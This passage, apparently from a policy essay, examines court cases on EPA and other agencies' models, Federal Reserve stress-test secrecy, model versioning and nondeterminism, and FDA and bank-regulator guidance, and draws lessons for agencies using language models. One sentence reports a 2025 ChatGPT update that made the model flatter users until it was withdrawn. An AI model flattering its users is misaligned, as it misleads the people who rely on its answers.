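The end of *Chevron* can still affect models indirectly, because a statute may determine what an agency must show with a model. In *Appalachian Power*, the Clean Air Act let EPA act against power plants and factories that contributed significantly to another state's smog. EPA had modelled all of each state's man-made emissions together, including those from cars, and conceded that the plants and factories might have fallen below its threshold if it had modelled them alone. The companies argued that the Act required a separate finding for the plants and factories. The court called EPA's reading reasonable, though perhaps not the best one, and deferred to it under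 *Chevron*. A court today would have to choose the best reading itself. If it agreed with the companies, even a good model of the combined emissions would not have been enough.

### Reasons and accuracy

In *Midwest Ozone* the D.C. Circuit repeated that judges do not look at an agency's decision as a scientist would, and check only that it meets minimal standards of rationality. *Appalachian Power* shows how strictly the court keeps to this role. The court said that the states that preferred their own growth forecasts to EPA's "may even be correct", but it ruled against them because they had not proved it. It also said that EPA might be right about its growth rates, but ruled against the agency on that point because it had given no reason for them.

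EPA responded in 2002 by keeping the same growth rates and adding the missing explanation. The case returned to the D.C. Circuit as *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). EPA pointed out that the period it had modelled, 2001 to 2010, covered most of the period it was regulating, and said that adding earlier years would have cost money and forced it to simplify other parts of the model. It also produced historical records showing that fuel use had fallen for several years in a row, so a forecast of decline was not absurd. This time the companies lost. They also raised a new objection to EPA's forecasts of electricity demand, but the court told them they should have raised it years earlier.

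Later data helped EPA. Fuel use had fallen in both of the states where it had cast doubt on the projections in 2001, and Michigan's was by then 8.7 per cent below the forecast for 2007. The judges said the evidence against the projections had "greatly diminished". Accuracy therefore mattered to some extent, because a visible conflict with the facts had obliged EPA to explain itself, and that conflict had since lessened. But the judges did not decide whether the forecast was right. They ruled in April 2004, when nobody could yet know how much fuel the plants would burn in 2007.

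## Documentation, disclosure and fixed versions

EPA had published the growth rate it used, the years the rate covered and the resulting forecasts, so the companies in *Appalachian Power* could show that EPA had taken the rate from the wrong years. If they had seen only the final emissions budgets, they could have said little more than that the numbers looked low.

A critic needs to know a model's structure, the data that went into it, what its makers assumed and where they know it goes wrong. Anyone who wants to rerun it also needs the exact version, input files and settings. Agencies have learned, partly by losing cases, to supply most of this information, but developers of language models supply much less.

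### What EPA wants on record

EPA's own standard is its *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009), which advises its staff but does not bind them. Under it, the documentation starts with the decision the model is meant to inform and the level of confidence that decision needs. It then covers the system's boundaries, the processes the model includes, the equations, and the reasons for choosing this approach over another. Modellers should list each parameter value and its source, or explain how they estimated it if they had no data. They should also describe known errors in the inputs and in the model's structure.

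A complete file for an AERMOD run would give the height of the chimney and who measured it, which airport supplied the weather records, and which release of the program produced the result. A company's consultant could then repeat the run with weather records from a different airport and see whether the result changed.

Even a careful report can omit choices that exist only in the program's code. In the plume equation the wind speed is in the denominator, so the predicted concentration rises without limit as the wind speed approaches zero. A program therefore needs some rule for calm hours. A modeller may not think the rule worth mentioning, though it could matter to a town in a still valley. Publishing the code as well as a description of it helps readers find such choices.

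EPA prefers models that anyone can obtain, but it accepts a proprietary one if that is the best available. It then expects public documentation of the theory, of how the developers checked the program for errors, and of why the results are reliable enough for the purpose. It also wants outsiders to have as much of the input and output data as possible, so that they can try to replicate the results. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with models that banks buy from vendors, and any agency that rents a language model will have it too.

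### Models disclosed too late

In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), a steel company asked EPA to take its waste off the list of hazardous wastes. EPA refused, relying on a model of how chemicals leaching from waste spread through groundwater. As McGarity and Wagner recount, the agency had never opened this model to public comment. EPA said it did not have to, because the model was a statement of policy and not a rule.

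The D.C. Circuit looked at how EPA had used the model and found that the agency treated its basic propositions about how much contamination a given amount of waste causes as settled, with "almost no readiness to re-examine" them. EPA pointed out that it had mentioned the model in an earlier rulemaking, but the judges thought the mention was too brief to give the company fair warning. EPA had also replied to the company's criticisms, but the judges thought the replies showed a closed mind.

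So a model can become a rule through the way staff use it, whatever the agency calls it. This could easily happen with a language model. An office might start by using one to do the initial sorting of applications, with staff free to overrule it, and find two years later that staff almost never overrule it.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck drivers' hours, used a model of crash risk to defend raising the daily driving limit from ten hours to eleven and letting drivers restart their weekly count after 34 hours off duty. The agency had changed how the model treated the effect of each extra hour of driving, but it disclosed the new method only when it issued the final rule. After the consumer group Public Citizen sued, the D.C. Circuit struck down both rule changes in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), because the public had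 had no chance to comment on the method and the agency had not explained important steps in it.

The same court had excused EPA's late studies in *Small Refiner* because the refiners could not show that the delay had hurt them. Public Citizen, however, could name the steps it would have disputed, and those steps bore directly on whether an eleventh hour of driving was safe.

EPA's handling of its air model in *Chemical Manufacturers Association* is an example of adequate notice. The agency described the basis of the model in its proposal, gave reasons for its assumptions, asked for comments on them, answered the important ones and changed some of the model's settings as a result. The court approved of these steps in passing, and McGarity and Wagner recommend the passage to agencies as a checklist. EPA lost the case despite this disclosure because the model did not suit the chemical.

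### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, had a better reason than EPA for keeping a model to itself. Each year it tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It invents a scenario, with figures for things like unemployment and house prices, and its models estimate what each bank would lose. The result helps to set how much capital the bank must hold. In simplified form,

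buffer = max(2.5%, (R₀ − Rmin) + d)

where R₀ is the bank's capital ratio at the start, Rmin is the lowest ratio it reaches in the imagined recession, and d is a year of planned dividends, measured on the same scale. The models determine Rmin. For a big bank, one percentage point can mean billions of dollars that it can't pay out to shareholders.

The Fed published a general account of its methods but not the full equations, so banks could not reproduce their own results. It feared that a bank that knew the equations would move its money into assets for which the model projected low losses. If the model underestimated losses on warehouse loans, for example, every bank would have a reason to make more of them, and the error would weaken the whole banking system.

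According to Hintze (2026), the banks objected that the secrecy led to volatile and sometimes unwarranted results. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the test, and that same month industry groups sued it, demanding more transparency and a say in how it made the rules. Their complaint was much like McLouth's, with far more money at stake. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

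On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comment on its models, how it designs scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios. It proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions, along with the reasons for them. It later extended the comment period to 21 February 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). The Fed still ran the 2026 test, but it froze banks' existing buffers through 2027, so the results did not change them. After that, it may calculate new buffers with models that reflect the comments (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*).

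The Board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. It will now ask for comment every year, and it will average each bank's results over two years, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. An article on a Chinese financial news site, 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the yearly comment on models covers significant changes to them, and that averaging starts in 2028 so that only models the public has commented on will count. The Fed expects the reforms to reduce the year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do roughly that. If a bank's results x vary independently from year to year, the change in a two-year average is

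(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

which is typically half the size of the change between two single results.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and use it instead to look for weak spots. Nobody knows yet how much banks will game the test. Gaming may also be hard to detect, since a bank that buys warehouse loans can always claim an ordinary business reason for buying them.

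Secrecy made some sense for the Fed because banks can adjust to what they learn. Publishing EPA's equations, by contrast, doesn't change how smoke drifts. A regulator that tests a company's language model is closer to the Fed's position, because a developer who sees the test questions can train the model on them. The regulator could publish how it writes and scores the questions but withhold the questions. The Fed has given up that compromise by opening both its models and its scenarios to comment.

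### Two versions, two answers

Agencies also replace their models, and an outsider who studied the old version may find that the new one gives a different answer. This happened to Mississippi in the Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. EPA* (2025).

When EPA lowered the national limit for ozone from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015, every state had to submit a plan that would, among other things, prevent its pollution from contributing significantly to violations in other states. EPA predicted which air monitors would have trouble meeting the limit in 2023, then modeled how much of the ozone at each one came from each state. A contribution of 0.7 parts per billion, one per cent of the limit, was enough to require a closer look. In February 2023 EPA disapproved the plans of 21 states, and Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas challenged its decisions in the Fifth Circuit.

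| State | Modelling in its plan | State's own threshold | What that modelling showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | EPA's, starting from 2011 | 1 ppb | At most 0.79 ppb, at a monitor near Houston | Disapproval set aside |
| Louisiana | EPA's, starting from 2011 | 1 ppb | 1.71 to 4.72 ppb at five monitors in Texas | Disapproval upheld |
| Texas | Its own, starting from 2012 | 0.7 ppb | Above the threshold at 16 monitors in Arizona, California and Colorado | Disapproval upheld |

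Mississippi submitted its plan in September 2019, using the EPA modelling then available. By February 2022, when EPA proposed to reject the plan, the agency had newer modelling that started from 2016 and put Mississippi above 1 part per billion at several monitors. EPA therefore called the state's choice of threshold "inconsequential", since Mississippi now exceeded both.

Many commenters complained that EPA was judging old plans by new data. EPA gave them all a single reply, that it had assessed each plan on its own merits, and it told the court that the newer modelling had only confirmed its conclusions. That was wrong for Mississippi, which was under its threshold of 1 part per billion in the older modelling and over it only in the newer modelling. The Fifth Circuit found that EPA had neither noticed nor explained this. EPA also tried to defend itself by criticising the threshold, but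 it had already called the threshold irrelevant.

The newer modelling made no such difference to Louisiana and Texas, whose plans showed contributions above their own thresholds. Both states argued that the contributions were not persistent enough to matter. Louisiana, for instance, traced the paths of air reaching the Texas monitors and found that only 28 per cent passed through Louisiana. EPA answered that a path shows where air has been but not how much ozone the state added to it, and that the modelled contributions were already averages over the five to ten worst days. The court accepted this. EPA also noted that Louisiana's contributions exceeded the threshold at some monitors in both the older and newer modelling, although the monitors changed.

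The judges left open whether EPA could use newer modelling, and noted that the D.C. Circuit had allowed it in 2019. Making an agency ignore its best information would be odd. But EPA had to recognise and disclose when a change of version had decided the outcome. An agency that tests one version of a language model and then uses another could easily make the same mistake, particularly if the vendor gives both versions the same name.

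### What developers disclose about language models

When a developer releases a major language model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, and the risks it found. Some system cards run to well over a hundred pages, but they tend to cover testing in much more detail than how the developer made the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) set this pattern. OpenAI published pages of test results but declined to disclose the model's size, its architecture, the computing power used, or how the company assembled the training data, citing competition and safety.

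*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. The average was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition revised the items and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and what happened once people were using their models. IBM's score suggests that other companies could disclose most of this information if they chose to.

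European law now requires developers to record some of the missing information. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models released since August 2025 must keep technical documentation on the design, the training process, the origin of the data and the energy consumed. An accompanying voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this, and commits signatories to update the form when the model changes and to keep the old versions for ten years. The same practice might have helped EPA avoid some of its trouble in Mississippi.

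Most of this documentation goes to the authorities if they ask for it, and a smaller part goes to companies that build products on the model. The public gets a summary of the training data, which must name the largest websites the developer copied. Confidential documents may be enough for a regulator judging a company's model, but they are much less useful to an American agency that wants to base a rule on a language model, because people who comment on the rule also need to see its basis.

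Other gaps would remain even if every developer were as open as IBM. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model produced one answer and not another. Researchers can sometimes trace parts of the computation, but not all the way from training data to output. If a user asks the model for its reasons, it generates more text by the same process, and that text may not describe what happened inside the network. A company with a legal duty to disclose could therefore hand over a list of websites, but not a full explanation of the model's answers.

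Agencies sometimes criticise a model without knowing what is wrong inside it. EPA thought Texas had forecast too little ozone for 2023 at monitors within the state, but found no clear cause in the state's modelling. So it compared the forecasts with measurements from 2020. For the forecasts to be right, ozone at many monitors would have had to fall by more than 5 parts per billion in three years, although it had been falling by only about 1 a year. The industry groups objected that this was a "ballpark estimate", which was EPA's own term. The Fifth Circuit accepted the comparison as a reason to doubt the forecasts, though EPA's disapproval did not depend on it. A critic can test a language model from the outside in the same way, as long as the developer or agency lets the critic run it.

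### Models that change

Someone who runs a language model today may not get the model that the agency ran last month. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The model correctly identified whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time in March and 51 per cent in June, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A change in how the model responded to the wording of the question could have caused the drop, so the result does not prove that the model had become less capable. Either way, an agency that had built a procedure around the March version could not assume that the procedure still worked in June.

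The developer of a consumer product such as ChatGPT can replace the model without changing the name users see. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Business customers can usually ask for a fixed, dated version, but developers retire those too, sometimes within a year or two.

Even a fixed version of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it draws tokens at random. Some environmental models used in regulation also make thousands of random draws, to represent uncertain inputs. The modeller records the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that anyone can repeat it. With a language model, a user can set the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely token. In principle, the answer should then never vary.

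In practice it often does. Horace He (2025), of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. The cause lies in the arithmetic. Computers round off numbers as they go, so the order of a sum can affect its result. On a machine that rounds to 16 digits,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

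A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting difference is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely it can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. He's team rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The model ran more slowly, and a customer who rents a model over the internet normally can't make this change.

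### The draft rule for drug factories

European drug regulators have proposed to exclude this kind of variation from critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its guidelines on manufacturing medicines and took comments until October. For critical uses, the draft allows only models that are both static, meaning they do not go on learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for critical work, but may use them for other tasks if a qualified person checks that the output is suitable.

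This makes sense in a factory. An inspector can test a camera system that rejects cracked vials on the same photographs a year later and see whether its results have changed. If the model is deterministic, one test on a photograph also shows how it will handle that exact photograph again.

Determinism is still a weak guarantee of quality, because a static model can be wrong about the same cracked vial every time. A fixed answer to one prompt is also little evidence of how the model will answer a slightly different prompt, and no two letters from the public are the same. He's experiment suggests that a language model could pass the draft's test for determinism, at least on suitable hardware. The ban on language models must therefore rest on something else, perhaps the difficulty of testing a system that can output any text at all. That would be a reasonable worry, but it applies much more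 to a freely written report than to a choice between "cracked" and "intact".

### Keeping a copy

The simplest way to keep a model from changing is to save a copy. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agency can store the weights file with the software and settings it used, and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. Commenters can then run the same model on their own documents. For example, a trade association that suspects the model misreads technical letters can write fifty of them to test it.

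Open weights do not reveal the training data, so a critic may not be able to tell whether that data included the agency's test documents. Running the larger models also requires expensive hardware. The AI Act exempts many free, open models from much of its documentation duty, so an agency may get the model but less information about how the developer made it.

If the agency prefers a model it can only rent, it can ask for a dated version. But more than five years passed between Mississippi's submission of its plan and the court's ruling, and a vendor could easily have withdrawn a model in that time. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't cover continued access for customers. An agency could pay for a contract that guarantees access until the period for lawsuits has ended.

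The agency should in any case save the prompts, settings and outputs. This record might be enough for a court, which would not normally rerun the model. It is less useful to commenters, who can read the answers the agency got but can't see how the model would have answered a different question.

An agency that freezes a model also keeps faults that the developer has since fixed. When the agency moves to a new version, it can run both versions on the same material, much as EPA could compare Louisiana's results in its older and newer modelling. If the old version sorted 10,000 public comments and the new one classifies 300 of them differently, staff can read those 300 and check whether any raises a point that the agency has failed to answer.

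## Matching a model to a stated purpose

EPA properly disclosed its air model in *Chemical Manufacturers Association* but still lost, because it had applied the model to a chemical that does not behave as the model assumes.

EPA's 2009 modelling guidance advises modellers to state a model's application niche, which it describes as the conditions under which using the model is scientifically defensible. Judges seldom use the term, but in three cases between 1986 and 1998 they overturned EPA decisions because the agency had used a model outside its niche or could not show that the use fell within it.

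### A solid, a lake and a landfill

The chemical was methylene diphenyl diisocyanate, or MDI, which is used to make polyurethane foam. It was one of 189 hazardous air pollutants that Congress had told EPA to control. A factory could put off the strictest controls for six years if it made an early cut of 90 per cent in its total emissions of these pollutants. It could make up for a small cut in one pollutant with a larger cut in another. But if EPA classed a pollutant as "high risk", extra cuts in ordinary pollutants counted only a tenth as much towards making up for a small cut in that one.

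According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), EPA drew up most of the high-risk list by modelling an imaginary factory. The factory released ten tons a year of an unnamed gas, at 20°C, from a single 10-metre chimney. The model put the concentration nearby at 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre, and EPA used that figure for every pollutant. It then looked up each pollutant's reference concentration, an estimate of the most that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. A pollutant went on the list if

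5.02 / RfC ≥ 10

where RfC is the reference concentration in the same units. MDI's was 0.05, which gives a ratio of about 100.

But MDI is a solid at 20°C. When it gets into the air, it usually travels as fine particles, which the industry said would soon settle. EPA replied that factories probably released MDI hot, although the record showed it was still solid at 37°C. The court found no rational relationship "between the model and the molecule" and threw out the listing.

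The judges accepted some mismatch between the model and the factories. The industry had also complained that MDI leaks from many points around a factory, whereas the model assumed one chimney. EPA admitted that this assumption tends to raise the predicted concentration. But most factories released most of the pollutants from chimneys, and nobody had produced specific evidence that MDI was different, so the court let the simplification stand.

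The court added that the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely judges will examine evidence that it fits poorly. EPA had at first proposed a "reality check", under which it would list a pollutant only if at least one plant reported emitting more than ten tons a year. It dropped the check because small plants do not report. When the industry then presented evidence that no plant emitted that much MDI, EPA dismissed it as irrelevant. This left the procedure with no way to correct the model's result for a chemical that the model did not suit.

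There was a second mismatch, in the toxicity value. EPA had said it was looking for serious effects such as cancer, but MDI's reference concentration came from a study in which rats developed nasal irritation. The number may have been sound, but it was based on a different kind of effect from the one EPA had said it was looking for.

EPA used CRSTER, a plume model then on its own list of recommended models, to set limits on sulphur dioxide from two power plants on the shore of Lake Erie. In *Ohio v. EPA* (1986), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that EPA had acted arbitrarily because it had not tested CRSTER against measurements at the two plants. The location mattered because air coming off a lake on a warm day is cool and stable. A plume can travel inland with little mixing until it meets air heated by the ground, where turbulence may bring it down to the surface all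 at once. A plume model that ignores the shoreline will not predict this.

*Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998) concerned a physical model, a laboratory test that imitates acidic water trickling through a landfill of household rubbish. Technicians soak crushed waste in dilute acid and measure what dissolves. EPA used the test to set a treatment standard for a waste from aluminium smelting. The treated waste went to its own landfill, where conditions were strongly alkaline, and the liquid draining out contained more arsenic and fluoride than the test had predicted. EPA knew this but kept using the test, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the standard. The test understated the danger, whereas the model of MDI had probably exaggerated it, and EPA lost both cases.

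The challengers in these cases could name what took the model outside its niche. It was usually something anyone could check, such as temperature, location or acidity.

### EPA's preferred models

For air pollution, EPA has turned the idea of a niche into a procedure. Its *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, last revised in November 2024, is Appendix W to Part 51 of the federal environmental regulations. An addendum lists the preferred models and the purpose of each. AERMOD is for most sources at short range, CTDMPLUS is for tall chimneys near hills, and OCD is for offshore and coastal sources.

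Anyone who uses a preferred model as the Guideline directs doesn't have to formally demonstrate that it is suitable. When no model is clearly superior, EPA also considers cost, availability and how familiar people are with each model, so the preferred model isn't always the most accurate. If a user changes the model in a way that alters its concentration estimates, it loses its preferred status and the user must justify it. By the same logic, an agency that rewords a language model's prompt, and so changes some of the answers, would have to justify the result as a new model.

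A company or state that wants to use something else needs approval from EPA's regional office, which must get the agreement of a central office called the Model Clearinghouse. There are three grounds for approval:

- The alternative gives equivalent results, meaning that its highest concentrations come within 2 per cent of the preferred model's.
- A statistical comparison with measured air quality shows that the alternative performs better for the application in question.
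- No preferred model exists for the job, and the alternative meets five further conditions.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments on a proposed rule and wants a language model to sort them by topic, so that each one reaches the right specialist. The first two grounds involve comparison with a preferred model, and nobody has designated one for reading comments. The agency's own staff would be a poor substitute, because two people who sort the same comments can easily disagree about more than 2 per cent of them, and the staff would then fail the test of equivalence too. The agency would therefore have to rely on the third ground and meet its five conditions.

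The first condition is scientific peer review. Outside reviewers can examine the list of topics, the prompt and the results of a trial run. They can't examine how the developer built the model unless the developer lets them, so the agency can meet the condition for its procedure but only partly for the underlying model.

Next, the agency must show on theoretical grounds that the model is applicable to the problem. For AERMOD, that means showing that its equations describe the physics at the site. For a language model, the best available argument is that sorting letters by topic depends on regularities in how people use words, and that the model has learnt such regularities from a huge amount of text. This is a reason to expect the model to do fairly well, but it doesn't indicate which letters the model will misfile, and the Clearinghouse would not accept a dispersion theory that vague. Theoretical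 applicability is the only one of the five conditions that a language model fails, unless EPA were to accept test results in place of theory.

The agency can meet the third condition, that the necessary data exist and are adequate, because the comments are in its files and staff can sort a sample by hand for comparison. But if 1 per cent of the letters concern, say, the effect of the rule on tribal land, a random sample of 500 will contain about five, far too few to tell whether the model recognises the topic. Staff would have to search for more.

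The agency must then show that the model is not "inappropriately biased" for regulatory use. In air modelling, the usual worry is a model that consistently predicts too little pollution. A model that sorts comments might file long technical objections under "general opposition", where no engineer will see them. This error is much worse than sending an engineer a few comments that raise no specific point, because the agency has a legal duty to answer important criticisms. Staff can check for it by comparing the model's sorting with their own, separately for each kind of comment.

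The last and easiest condition is a written protocol. Preferably before seeing any results, the agency writes down the model version, the prompt, the topics, how staff will draw the sample, and what error rate would make them abandon the idea.

So a language model could meet three of the conditions fully and one partly. An agency whose model failed only the test of theory would still be in a better position than EPA was with MDI, because it would have evidence from the actual letters it had to sort.

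### Any number of uses

The comment sorter looks manageable because someone has already narrowed a general-purpose model to one job. The underlying model has no niche of its own, since it can also draft a contract, translate a recipe or find a bug in a program. The developer's usage policy doesn't define one, because it lists permitted uses rather than tasks the model does well.

Defining a niche also helps people judge where else a test result applies. If AERMOD does well at one flat inland site, there is good reason to expect the same at another with similar chimneys and weather, because the same equations apply and an engineer can compare the conditions. With a language model, it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. For example, success at sorting letters by topic is little evidence that a model can pick out the letters that raise a new legal argument, because the second task requires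 knowing which arguments are already in the file. The two tasks may nevertheless look similar to an office manager.

People can badly misjudge which tasks a model is suited to. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which several hundred consultants at Boston Consulting Group did business tasks, some of them with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On another task, which required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with interview notes, about 84 per cent of those without it reached the right answer, against 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. The researchers had designed that task to defeat the model, so the size of the gap isn't typical, and GPT-4 is long out of date. But these were professionals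 doing familiar work, and many of them did not notice that the task was beyond the model's abilities.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in language models' scores across a range of standard tests, so a model that does well on one test will usually do well on others. An agency can use such scores to help choose which model to try, but not to predict whether that model will misfile 2 per cent of its letters or 20 per cent.

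### Validating a use

One option is to ask only whether a model is good enough for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, proposed a procedure for this in its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft is for companies that want to use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines a model's "credibility" as trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The company earns that trust by collecting evidence.

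The first of the procedure's seven steps is to define the question. In one of FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials had to stay in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to know which participants are at low enough risk to go home.

The second step is to define the context of use, which covers what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the same question. In the example, a model would predict each participant's risk from their medical details, and that prediction alone would determine who goes home.

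In the third step the company assesses model risk, which FDA bases on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Here the risk is high because the model decides alone and a mistake could kill someone. FDA rates the risk as medium for a model that checks from camera images whether vials of an injected drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could harm patients too, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model has less influence.

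The company then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, which describes the model, its training data and how the company will test it. The higher the model risk, the more the plan has to contain. The fifth step is to carry out the plan, and the sixth is to report the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, the company decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or narrow or abandon the intended use.

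None of these steps requires the model to have a niche of its own, so a company can apply them to a language model. For example, a company might use one to read reports of side effects from doctors and patients and pick out those that describe serious harm. If staff read every report anyway, and the model only decides which they read first, its influence is small. If nobody reads the reports that the model passes over, its influence is large. The company then needs strong evidence that the model rarely misses a report of serious harm, which takes far more testing even though the model and the reports are the same.

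FDA adapted the early steps from ASME V&V40, an engineering standard written for physics-based models of medical devices. An engineer who has tested a model of a heart valve at two blood pressures can use the laws of fluid flow to argue that the model will also be accurate at pressures in between. A company with a language model has no such laws to rely on, so its test cases have to resemble the real ones much more closely. FDA's measure of risk doesn't reflect this, because it depends on how the model is used, not on what kind of model it is. That is reasonable for deciding how much evidence to ask for, but the plan in the fourth step has to account for the kind of model.

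The draft also excludes AI that companies use for drug discovery, or for internal efficiency where it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. The second exclusion covers drafting submissions to FDA, which is the kind of work people give to language models.

FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

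FDA is considering a different approach for medical devices. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on the potential of generative AI and what it called its "unique risks". RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the idea as "competency-based". The word suggests something like the way medical boards license doctors, by examining general skills without testing every treatment a doctor might give. That would suit a product with open-ended uses, but it relies on success in one task being good evidence about others. Examiners have long experience of which human skills go together, but nobody has comparable experience with language models.

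### The bank regulators' exclusion

US bank regulators made the opposite choice. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

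Under the definition alone, whether the guidance covered a language model would have depended partly on its use. A model that drafts a letter to a customer produces no quantitative estimate, so it would fall outside the definition. If the bank asked the same model for the probability that the customer will repay a loan, it would produce a number, but whether a statistical theory lay behind that number would be open to dispute. The footnote excludes the technology whatever the bank does with it, even though the rest of the guidance makes the effort a bank spends on a model depend largely on its use.

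Like FDA, the regulators say that developers of other models should begin with a clear statement of purpose and let it guide their choice of data, methods and tests. A bank that wants to use a model for another purpose should consider analyzing the new use and its limits further, and check whether its existing controls are enough. A model that accurately predicts defaults on mortgages can still be dangerous if a manager applies it to credit cards.

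A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. Validation means examining the design and assumptions, comparing the outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor the model in use. The guidance also calls for critical review by independent people with the standing to get the model changed. How thorough this work should be depends on the model's materiality, which combines how much business it affects with how important its purpose is. The regulators also relax the demand for theory that the comment sorter failed to meet. They say that for some models, comparing the results with another model's or using techniques for interpreting the outputs may be more practical than evaluating the theoretical construction.

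A bank that buys a model should still understand its design, the data behind it and its performance, and keep checking that it suits the purpose, even if the vendor keeps the code, data or method secret. Few banks could do that for a rented language model, because most developers disclose little about training data. The regulators do not give this as a reason for the exclusion, but the requirement would have been difficult to enforce.

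Strictly speaking, regulators could not have enforced the guidance on language models, because it sets no binding standards. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The exclusion therefore exempts language models only from advice, and according to the footnote, banks should rely on their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need.

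An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing banks down. But it criticises regulators for removing that framework without supplying another, while examiners will still ask each bank how it tests language models. The 2011 principles can work for a narrow use, however. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, applies them to a language model that reduces false alarms when a bank screens for sanctioned people and companies. It proposes measuring, among other things, how much the model's answers change with the wording of the prompt and how well they agree with human judgement. Sanctions screening is a favourable case, because trained staff already decide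 which alarms are false.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They did not appear to have issued one by early December 2026.

State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In September, meanwhile, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal agencies had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year, and in the same month state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite course (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that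 examiners already had some suitable tools.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", the federal government's term for all artificial intelligence since an executive order this autumn (FDA, 2026). The first of the framework's sixteen components is a defined purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, what data it can access and what actions it can take.

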